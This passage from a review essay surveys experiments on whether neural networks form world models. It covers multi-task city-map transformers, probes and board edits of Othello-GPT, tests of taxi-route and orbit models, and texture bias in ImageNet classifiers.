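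Another commenter, orthonormal, objected that agreement in familiar situations doesn't guarantee agreement in situations outside human experience. In the toy network, for example, an encoding that works for every question about the eight states could assign any of its codes to a ninth state absent from training, such as a beach with a lifelike statue of a cow. Asking more questions about the original eight would not change that. In some new situations, there may not even be a settled human concept to match. Land ownership seemed clear until aeroplanes began to fly overhead and courts had to decide how far up an owner's rights extended.

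Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, competence at many goals within one unchanging environment doesn't require as much causal knowledge. If two features always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, and it will go wrong only when something separates them. Training could address some of this gap by varying the environment as well as the questions.

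## Experiments that add tasks to a world of known structure

Artificial worlds are better than photographs for testing these arguments. Nobody can list everything a photograph shows, but a researcher decides what exists in an artificial world. The researcher can therefore compare a network's representation with the true structure, and change the number of tasks while the world stays the same. People also ask about photographs in terms of human concepts. The training data for an artificial world can leave out human language, so the network has no human concepts to copy.

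### Five hidden numbers

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, built one of the simplest worlds of this kind. Every item consists of five hidden numbers. If the items were berries, one number might be the colour and another the shape. The network receives only a scrambled version of these numbers, a pattern across many units of which only about 4% are active at a time. The pattern still contains all the information, but a readout trained to recover one of the numbers from half of the possible items does badly on the other half.

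As in the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues, each task is a yes-or-no question about which side of a straight boundary an item lies on, and the boundaries have random directions. Johnston and Fusi trained ten networks for each number of tasks and examined the last layer before the answers. They trained a simple readout to answer a new question using items from one half of the space, then tested it on the other half. This test is stricter than an ordinary linear probe. For example, a readout might learn to tell red from blue on round berries and then be tested on long ones. It can succeed only if the network represents colour in much the same way whatever the shape.

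A network trained on a single task mapped the whole world onto a line from "no" to "yes" and lost most other information about it. With one or two tasks, readouts did badly even on the half of the space they had learned from. With eight tasks, readouts answered new questions correctly more than 90% of the time on the other half. With nine, a readout for the exact value of a hidden number explained more than 80% of its variation, although the network had been trained only on yes-or-no answers. So the information claim holds in this world, for roughly the reason given in the counting argument.

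When each question applied only to part of the space, the networks needed 14 tasks instead of eight or nine, but the outcome was the same. The result also held for pictures of chairs and simple shapes, where the hidden numbers included position, rotation and size. Johnston and Fusi first ran the pictures through a network that had learned to recognise objects. That network's representation failed the test, but training on several tasks then produced one that passed. For chairs left out of this training, the new representation kept only a coarse version of the order.

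The kind of task mattered at least as much as the number, because adding tasks pushes a network towards a common format only if enough of them can use it. In one experiment, Johnston and Fusi cut each of the five dimensions into two or three sections, giving 32 or 243 cells, and created each task by assigning "yes" or "no" to every cell at random. These tasks depend on the same five numbers as before, but knowing the answer to one is almost no help in answering another, so no single arrangement helps with all of them. Networks trained only on these random tasks largely failed to develop the orderly format. When the training also included 15 straight-boundary tasks, networks developed the format even with more than 45 random tasks.

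Vafidis and colleagues also varied the number of hidden coordinates. In line with their theorem, readouts generalised poorly when there were fewer tasks than coordinates. Transformers did almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as coordinates, whereas recurrent networks, an older design that processes its input one step at a time, improved more gradually in worlds with many coordinates. More noise partly made up for fewer tasks. Recurrent networks trained on three tasks with noisier measurements did about as well as those trained on twelve with less noise. The format therefore depends on the network's design and the quality of its data as well as on the tasks.

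### Seven puzzles about cities

Those experiments compared each network with the true structure. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, also compared networks with one another, which is what the convergence claim requires. The world is a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each with more than 100,000 people. A city's position on it is ten times its longitude and ten times its latitude. The networks never see these coordinates. They see only solved puzzles about cities, in which each city has a random number for a name, so the name contains no clue to the location. A typical line of training text is

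`dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`

which gives the distance between two cities as 769 units, or 76.9 degrees on this map. Small transformers read such lines one character at a time and learn to predict the next character.

There are seven types of puzzle. Park first trained each network on a single type and plotted its activity for every city along the few directions in which that activity varied most. The last column of the table describes the resulting shapes.

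| Task | Question | Arrangement of the cities after training on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A surface |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline around several others? | A diffuse cloud |
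| Perimeter | How long is the outline around several cities? | A surface |
| Crossing | Do the lines joining two pairs of cities cross? | None, because the network did not learn the task |

The arrangements look very different, but a linear probe could recover the coordinates with high accuracy from networks trained on any one of the tasks except crossing. Even a network trained only to give compass directions had learned where the cities were. Johnston and Fusi's single-task networks, by contrast, discarded most of the information they were given. The difference is probably in how much a single task covers. Each of Johnston and Fusi's tasks only requires placing an item on one side of one boundary. Park's compass task requires relating each city to thousands of others, and those answers together nearly determine the city's position.

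Training on more tasks therefore added little information to Park's networks, but it changed how that information was arranged. Park calculated CKA between networks with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and triangle area and another trained on inside and perimeter. In the fifth of the six layers, some pairs of single-task networks scored as low as 0.48. Two networks could differ considerably even when they had learned the same task from different random starting points. When each network had learned two tasks, every task combination in Park's main comparison scored above 0.84 with every other. For networks with no shared task, the average levelled off near 0.85 in layers 4 to 6, with little difference between two tasks and three, but it was still rising in layer 3. In a network that learned all seven tasks, a plot of the main directions of variation showed the cities as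 a recognisable map of the world, without the need for a probe.

*Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, a shorter account of these experiments, helps to explain the rise. It reports that all the networks contain the map, and that training on several tasks strengthens it until it dominates their activity. CKA is very sensitive to such changes in strength, as the toy networks C and D showed. Much of the convergence among Park's networks may therefore be one shared component growing until it outweighs the structure specific to each task. This is still convergence, and it makes the map easier to find, but it doesn't mean that the networks' knowledge was different before and became the same.

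Park concludes that the variety of tasks causes the alignment, not just the quantity of data. Each network read 42 million lines in total, however many tasks it had. But Park generated one million different lines per task, so a single-task network read the same million lines 42 times, while a three-task network read three million different lines 14 times each. Some of the convergence could come from this greater variety of lines. Training single-task networks on three million different lines would separate the two explanations.

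Even in this simple world, the networks sorted cities partly by how their numbers were written. They grouped cities whose numbers begin with zero separately from the rest, wherever they were, perhaps because ordinary numbers in the answers never begin with zero. Park excluded these cities, about a tenth of the total, from the analysis of representations, so the clean map does not show them.

### A world with less in common

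All seven city puzzles depend on the same two coordinates. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses worlds in which the tasks have less in common. One of them consists of *permutations*, orderings of the numbers from 1 up to some limit. A network might have to find how many times a number is followed by a smaller one (twice in 3, 1, 4, 2), how many numbers match their position, or how long the longest rising sequence is. There are 32 such properties, and no small set of coordinates determines them all.

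Meng and colleagues trained transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 properties and then probed them for properties that weren't in their training. The average share of variation that the probes explained rose from 21% after one property to 31% after eight, then fell to 30% after sixteen. Probes on an untrained network explained 22%, so training on one property didn't improve the average result for the others. In a second world, made of tasks on whole numbers, the figure rose from 20% to 37% for transformers but showed no such trend for a simpler type of network. Training on more tasks made more information accessible to the probes, but the effect was modest and seems to depend on the type of network.

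The similarity scores were also much lower than Park's. Pairs of networks that had each learned one property had an average CKA of 0.14 if the two properties were mathematically related and 0.09 otherwise. In a separate experiment, each network in a pair learned four properties, none directly related to the other network's, and the average was 0.29. Meng and colleagues didn't set out to compare these two experiments, but going from one task to four seems to have raised similarity here too. Replacing unrelated properties with related ones did not reliably raise it. The gap between 0.29 and Park's 0.85 would be expected if Park's networks converged because all their tasks needed the same two numbers. But the networks also differed in size and in how well they had learned their tasks, so this comparison is rough.

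The single-property networks offer some clearer evidence that representations follow the structure of the world. Some pairs of properties match when the ordering is transformed in a particular way. For example, the number of steps down in an ordering equals the number of "recoils" in its inverse. Meng and colleagues gave one network an ordering and its partner the correctly transformed version, and CKA rose for all eight pairs of properties they tried. The networks had learned similar representations, but part of the similarity appeared only after the researchers transformed the inputs.

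Whether earlier training helped with a new task depended heavily on which tasks it had included. After training on eight tasks with whole numbers, a transformer learned to subtract one from a number using 20 examples, and got 72% of answers right. The eight tasks included adding one, and without that task the score fell to 17%. On most other new tasks, the model learned very little from 20 examples, and it got no answers right when the task was to sort a list. These results suggest that the model benefited from an overlap between two particular tasks more than from a general understanding of numbers.

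### Tasks that help and tasks that compete

Park's crossing task is the best evidence for learning tasks together. A network trained on this task alone stayed near chance and never formed a map. When the task was paired with any one of the other six, the network learned to judge crossings accurately. Park suggests that the other task supplies the coordinates, which make it much easier to judge whether two lines cross. If so, broader training produced a world model where narrow training produced none, but for a different reason than in the counting argument. There, a second task rules out shortcuts, whereas here it helped the network find a solution when it had none.

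Adding tasks can also make learning harder. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which a hidden rule determines each number from the two before it. A two-layer network learned a mixture of two rules, and deeper or wider networks learned three. None learned four rules mixed together from the start, but the two-layer network did learn four when the researchers introduced them one at a time. It could also handle ten rules if a label showed which rule applied at each step. Park's puzzles all begin with such a label, like "dist" or "cross", that specifies what to compute. Networks that have to infer the task from a passage might have more trouble with a long list of tasks than Park's did.

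Meng and colleagues also gave every network the same number of training steps, so networks with more tasks practiced each one less. Accuracy at addition fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with sixteen. The sixteen-task network was also worse than the eight-task network at learning to subtract one, and doubling its training closed only part of the gap. A task constrains a network's representation only to the extent that the network learns it, so being mediocre at sixteen tasks may constrain the representation less than being good at eight.

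Chen and colleagues also found that a requirement can have almost no influence if it counts for little in training. Some of their sequences add the previous three numbers, leaving out multiples of 127:

*q*ₜ = *q*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₂ + *q*ₜ₋₃

A little algebra turns this into *q*ₜ = 2*q*ₜ₋₁ − *q*ₜ₋₄, which needs only two earlier numbers and gives the same results for every prediction except the first, which it can't make because only three numbers come before it. Networks tended to learn the shorter formula and get the first prediction wrong. When Chen and colleagues made errors on that prediction count 40 times as much, the networks learned the original rule. Only that prediction distinguished the two formulas, and it was too rare in ordinary training to matter. Questions that distinguish a shortcut from a real understanding of a scene could also be rare.

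Training on a large enough variety of tasks can change how a network deals with unfamiliar cases. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes transformers that see a series of examples and predict the next one, such as the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. A network trained on few different urns tends to behave as if no others exist, while one trained on many behaves as if it had learned the general method for estimating an urn's contents. This change appeared in several kinds of artificial task, but a change in behaviour doesn't by itself show how the network represents an urn.

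### New cities in the Atlantic

A map inside a network is a world model only if the network uses it. Park's most interesting experiment, which bears on this, adds 100 invented cities in the North Atlantic, called Atlantis. Park introduced them to the seven-task network by *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained network further on new data. In the simplest version, the new data were 100,000 puzzles of a single type, each involving at least one Atlantis city, plus some of the original puzzles to keep the network from losing what it had learned.

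Suppose someone with a good map learns how far a new city is from Lisbon, New York and Dakar. They can draw a circle around each of the three cities, find the point where the circles meet, and then work out the new city's direction from Madrid. The network received at least 1,000 puzzles per new city on average, far more than this method needs. After fine-tuning on distances, it could answer distance puzzles about Atlantis but did not improve at any other type. After fine-tuning on angles, however, it improved considerably at all the other types of puzzle about Atlantis.

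Park then fine-tuned models on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do as well on every type of puzzle as the better of its two tasks did alone. Pairs that included distance consistently fell short, because training on distance puzzles interfered with learning from the other task. To find where the models represented the new cities, Park fitted a probe to 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. The errors in position were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning tasks included distance as when they did not.

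A network that had Atlantis in its data from the beginning placed those cities as accurately as any others, so their mid-ocean location was not the cause. Limited capacity is also an unlikely explanation, since distance interfered in the same way in a network about four times as large. There was already a sign of the problem in the single-task networks, where those trained on distance were the least similar to the rest. Park calls distance a "divergent" task for that reason. More generally, the similarity between two single-task networks partly predicted whether fine-tuning on one task would help with the other. That would be hard to explain if the seven-task network relied on one shared map for everything.

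One possible explanation is that the network works out distances partly from some other encoding of the cities, which exists beside the map and which the probe doesn't detect. In that case, the map wouldn't count as a world model for distance puzzles, however clearly it showed up in the plots. Park raises the possibility that such representations are fractured, but leans towards another explanation. The network may use the shared map for cities it already knows, while fine-tuning on distance changes the network in ways that bypass the map. The network would then have a working shared map, but it would be hard to add new knowledge to it.

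Park calls the evidence correlational, and it does not settle whether the tasks share one map. A more direct test would shift the network's activity for an ordinary city in the direction that represents "further north" and check whether the network's answers about distances, angles and compass directions all change to match. If only some of them did, the tasks would not all be using the same map, even though they appeared to. Whatever the result, high CKA between networks is not enough to show that they will handle something new in the same way.

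### The map that the tasks define

Park's networks recovered the world as the puzzles define it, which differs somewhat from the real Earth. On the flat map, Tokyo and Los Angeles lie near opposite edges, 258 degrees of longitude apart, although the short way across the Pacific is only 102 degrees. A network that placed them close together would get its distance puzzles wrong. Park chose a flat world partly because linear probes can read it easily, and could have chosen a globe. Networks trained on different puzzles learned the same flat map because the same coordinates had generated all the puzzles. This result supports the convergence claim for tasks with a common source, but it can't show that a flat map, or any other, is a natural way to divide up the world.

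Park's experiment also provides no evidence for the human-likeness claim. Many people would guess that Rome is further south than New York, though it is slightly further north. A network with a human-like map would share such mistakes, but training on Park's puzzles penalises them. The more accurately the network learns its map, the less it should resemble people on questions like this one. None of the other experiments compares its networks with people either, because the researchers always measure success against the structure they built in.

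The networks are also tiny by current standards. Park's have six layers of 128 units each. They all share one architecture and one kind of input, so, as Park acknowledges, the experiments only partly test the idea that capable networks converge in general. A larger network can learn more tasks but also has more capacity to solve them separately, so size could change the results in either direction.

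How far the results apply to photographs depends on what people's questions have in common. Whether the man could touch the cow, which animal is nearer the camera and how far the boat is from the water all depend on the layout of the beach. These questions resemble Park's puzzles, and training on different sets of them might well lead networks to a similar map of the scene. Other questions, such as what colour the man's hat is and whether the boat would float, have little to do with each other, as is often true of two properties of a permutation. For such questions, the low similarity that Meng and colleagues found may better predict the result.

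## Models trained on a single prediction task in a known world

For most types of Park's city puzzles, a network trained on that type alone learned where the cities were. Other researchers have trained networks only to continue a sequence, such as the moves of a board game or the turns of a taxi. Their experiments show how much of a world model one narrow task can produce, and whether near-perfect predictions are good evidence that a network has one.

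### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, one playing black and the other white. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Discs can change colour many times, so working out which moves are legal requires keeping track of the whole game.

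Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C4 or H6, and the model learned to predict the next one. The training data did not include the rules or specify which squares are neighbours. By contrast, AlphaZero, which developed recognisable strategic concepts in chess, had the rules and the board built in. On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. A network trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%, which shows that the model had not just memorised games.

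Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activity. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while nonlinear probes, which were small networks, were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of nonlinear probe was wrong on about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so most of the computation must have happened inside Othello-GPT, rather than in a probe working out the board by itself from traces of the moves.

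To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked one disc, for example a white disc on E6, and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black. They repeated the edit in the following layers, which otherwise tended to restore the original colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.7 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been using memorized moves from similar positions in its training.

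By the definition used here, Othello-GPT has a world model, at least of the disc positions, and it learned that model from one narrow task. An AI system therefore doesn't need training on more general tasks to acquire a world model.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to tell black discs from white ones, but Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Neel Nanda first reported this in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives the full results. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no weighted sum can compute this combination, just as none could compute "a cow or a beach, but not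 both" from toy network C. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on up to 99.6% of squares, whereas linear probes for black, white and empty never did better than about 75%.

Editing the board also became much simpler. Adding the "mine" direction to the network's activity for a square changed the disc's owner, and the resulting predictions had an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as with the more elaborate method. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc, and the predictions had an average of 0.02 errors.

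Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a network. "Mine" and "yours" suit a game in which both players follow the same rules, and human players may well think in these terms too. But the researchers nearly missed this simple representation because they had probed for black and white, which seemed the obvious way to describe the board.

A network does not always use a board state that can be decoded from it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that the board could be decoded even from a one-layer network, but only deeper networks used it to make predictions. Even Othello-GPT does not seem to rely on the board alone. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board. As the board fills up, an empty square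 is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler clues may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, which led Nanda and colleagues to suggest that it uses more than one method to find legal moves.

### One rule or hundreds

A person following a game of Othello updates the board after each move by applying one rule about trapped discs. Othello-GPT has to reconstruct the position from the whole list of moves in a few steps, because it has only eight layers for a game of up to 60 moves and can't feed a board it has computed back into its earlier layers.

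Researchers who traced these steps in 2024 found what looked like a large collection of local rules. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This is sometimes wrong, for example when the move trapped none of the opponent's discs, and other rules must then correct it. The rule also applies only to those squares, so the network needs separate rules for the same pattern elsewhere on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for choosing moves, in which units in the later layers detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. It extends the 2024 work by using decision trees, chains of simple questions about the board, to search for units that follow rules.

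The 2024 researchers could not rule out that Othello-GPT also has a more compact method. If their account is right, the network represents the same board as a person does but has a very different understanding of how the board changes. This difference may come more from the transformer's design than from the narrow task, since a broader task would not allow the network to update a board one move at a time.

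*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) compared seven language models trained on Othello games, ranging from GPT-2 to versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters each. When trained on all the available synthetic games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to between about 3% and 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Models already trained on ordinary text often did worse than models that were not, so broader earlier training gave no clear advantage.

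Yuan and Søgaard then fitted a linear map from one model's representations to another's and measured how closely they matched. Similarity scores on the synthetic games ranged from about 73% to 97%, depending on the pair of models and how they fitted the map. They consider this stronger evidence of a world model than probes can provide, but the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves in about 27% to 38% of the synthetic positions. This means models can become similar before they have learned the rules, so their similarity doesn't show that they share an accurate representation of the board. Li and colleagues' edits remain better evidence because they show how the network uses its representation of the board.

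### A map of Manhattan

Researchers usually test a game-playing network by checking whether its next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect-4 to show how misleading this test can be. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column has no space left. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. A network would have to track the state of the board to predict the legal moves perfectly in every position, but it could be almost perfect while ignoring most of that state.

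They devised two stricter tests and applied them to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. They took the starting points and destinations from a dataset of real taxi rides and generated the routes between them. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The transformers learned to predict the next direction without ever seeing the street map, which has 4,580 intersections.

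- **Compression** checks whether the network treats two routes to the same place alike. Two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner by different streets. The same continuations are now possible for both, so the network should allow the same ones.
- **Distinction** checks whether the network can tell two situations apart. The taxis are now at different corners or have different destinations. Some continuations are possible for one and not for the other, and the network should find them.

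Each network learned from shortest routes, shortest routes under simulated traffic ("noisy" routes), or random walks. The table gives their scores, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows the share of trips that stayed valid when the researchers replaced about one direction in ten with another possible turn, as a road closure might.

| Training routes | Next direction possible | Current corner found by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction (share of differences found) | Valid trips with detours |
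|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, and a probe could usually read its location. Yet it rarely treated two routes to the same corner alike. Replacing 1% of its directions reduced the share of valid trips from 99% to 69%, whereas a driver with a map could have planned a new route from the new corner.

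Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that a network's directions implied. They started with the real intersections and used an algorithm that added a false street only when it could not explain a route without one. Even for the network trained on random walks, the resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Occasional random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers introduced such errors into correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one.

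All three networks had the same task, so the task can't explain the differences between them. The random walks supplied the most data, but quantity is unlikely to be the main reason, because the network trained on noisy routes did no better than the one trained on shortest routes, despite having about ten times as many. The variety of the routes probably matters more. Efficient routes cover only a small part of what can happen in a city, whereas random walks include wrong turns, loops and odd approaches to every corner.

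Broad training did not guarantee consistency either. Vafa and colleagues gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true (its compression score was only 0.21). These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about what current ones can do, but it shows that a system with very general training can give the right answers without keeping a consistent record of the situation.

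### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would go beyond describing them and learn the general law. They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

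Their test, an *inductive bias probe*, examines how the network generalises when it learns something new. The researchers choose a possible world model, in this case the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. They invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on those quantities, fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each, and check each copy's answers for new orbits. A network that represents orbits in Newton's terms should give similar answers for orbits in similar states, whatever the task. The transformer often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

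Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas then looked for the law behind them in five samples of solar systems, and found a different one each time. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not mention distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as its input.

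A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its own mass, so a network hardly needs to represent that mass to predict the planet's position. This test also requires the mass, because the force is proportional to it. That difference between the tasks can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas also left out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

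Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the way the network received its data was another cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. A linear probe showed that it had learned only a rough map of space, on which a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network was unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

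Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network now predicted well, but what it learned depended on how many past positions it was given. Given a long stretch of the orbit, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. Given only the most recent positions, its activity encoded the gravitational force. Their test was easier than the original one, since every planet orbited the same sun and mass was not a factor. They also knew that Newton's law needs only the last two positions when the time steps are short, so limiting the network to recent positions was an obvious thing to try.

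This result matters for the idea of a natural ontology because the same task led the network to describe these orbits with either ellipses or forces, depending on the length of its memory. Both descriptions are correct, and neither is better if the only task is predicting orbits. A wider range of tasks might have favoured forces, since they also apply to falling apples and tides.

### The same picture drawn in two ways

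Two networks can also produce the same outputs but be organised very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with small networks that each draw a single image. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and others learned to reproduce the same images by *gradient descent*, the standard training method. The evolved networks were much better organised.

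If the image is a face, one network might use a single part to draw both eyes, so changing that part alters both. Another might draw each eye with separate parts that also affect the mouth. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind a *fractured entangled representation*, fractured because knowledge that belongs together is split up, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. They suggest that gradient descent tends to produce such representations. They also question the belief that representations improve as models grow, for which they cite Huh and colleagues among others.

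The local rules in Othello-GPT look like an example, since they replace the game's one rule about trapped discs with many unconnected ones. But the evidence from single images is limited, because a network that draws one picture never has to reuse its knowledge, so good organisation would help it little. The evolved networks also differed from the others in both their training method and how they reached the image, so it is hard to say what caused their better organisation. And Johnston and Fusi's networks learned by gradient descent but still became orderly when they had enough tasks that could share a format.

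*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) discusses the hypothesis theoretically, without a new experiment. It points out that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed so far and still respond differently when someone intervenes in the world. In practice, the taxi networks' directions looked like those of a driver with a map until the researchers forced them off the route.

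### How much of the board a move depends on

Vafa and colleagues (2025) also studied Othello, with a less favourable result than the editing experiments. They took a transformer trained to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned it on new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. It was no better than a transformer trained on those tasks from scratch at giving the same answer for identical boards, and it confused different boards more often. They also fine-tuned a network of a different type to reproduce the board itself. It often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one, so it had recovered enough of the board to determine them.

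These results are consistent with the earlier findings. The edits show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board when it predicts moves, and the later tests show that such networks don't necessarily use that representation when they learn another task. In both cases, the network represents what its predictions depend on. Whether a move is legal in Othello can depend on discs anywhere along several lines, so the single task of predicting moves over millions of random games requires information about almost every square. In the Connect-4 variant, the prediction doesn't depend on the discs until a column is nearly full.

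The range of situations in the training data matters for the same reason. In the 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction tests to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well and could continue correctly after unexpected moves, while the version trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as the researchers introduced such moves. Experts avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, so their games seldom test what a network has learned about the rest. There were also far fewer championship games, which could account for part of the difference.

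A network's model of the world may also depend on whether training prepares it for later predictions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a "myopic" Othello network, whose processing of each move could adapt only to the prediction due at that point, not to later ones. Probes recovered much less of the board from it than from an ordinary network. That fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which an agent with goals only for the next step needs no world model. But the myopic network also learned less reliably and predicted moves less well, so the probes may have recovered less simply because it was a worse network.

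As in the eight-state world, an extra task would help only if it required information that the original task doesn't. A network that already predicts legal moves could count them without any more information about the board. Predicting which player is ahead would require the colour of every disc, including discs that don't affect which moves are legal next.

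## What image classifiers learn from category labels

A category label usually depends on only a small part of what a photograph shows, whereas the legality of an Othello move can depend on discs all over the board. Most evidence about what networks learn from labels comes from ImageNet, more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, 120 of which are dog breeds. The best-known results date from before 2020 and concern convolutional networks, which pass small pattern detectors over every part of an image and combine their outputs layer by layer. Some of those results no longer hold for classifiers trained with newer methods.

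### The cow and the pasture

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 of them in a pasture, and 1,000 photographs without cows, 50 of which show a pasture. A network that answered "cow" whenever it detected grass would be right 95% of the time. Grass is also easy to detect because it fills much of the picture and looks similar from every angle, whereas cows vary in pose and colour. Once the network had learned to detect grass, it would get only the 100 exceptions wrong, and it might memorise those instead of learning anything about cows.

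Ordinary testing would not reveal this shortcut, because researchers usually test a network on pictures set aside from the same collection, and about 95% of those would follow the same pattern. The network's dependence on grass would show up only with pictures from elsewhere, such as the cow on the beach.

In practice, image classifiers use backgrounds. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) cites a finding that networks are far better than people at classifying ImageNet pictures with the object removed. More recent classifiers often rely on backgrounds and even watermarks, according to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025).

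### A cat with an elephant's skin

A shortcut can also be part of the object itself. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether classifiers recognise objects by their shape or by their texture, such as the pattern of fur or skin. They made 1,280 images in which the two cues conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. To do this, they used a program that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

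When people chose either the shape's category or the texture's, they chose the shape's 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, which people found easier to understand internally than AlexNet. It was less human-like than AlexNet on this measure, so a network that is easier to understand doesn't always behave more like a person.

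Texture is enough to classify most ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and could not relate distant patches to one another. The correct category was still among its top five guesses for 70% of pictures. They then replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting. After training on these pictures, the small-patch network had a top-five accuracy of only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% after training on the original pictures. The network design and the 1,000 labels had not changed, so the narrow task allows a network to rely on texture but does not require it.

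*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original interpretation. In the altered images, the new texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage. It also included some colour and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Putting two cues in conflict shows which one determines a network's answer, but the network may still need the other to classify ordinary pictures.

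Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into squares and shuffled the squares, using 9 to disrupt the overall shape or 36 to break up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 photographs altered in these ways. The table gives some of the results as a share of each person's or network's accuracy on the original photographs.

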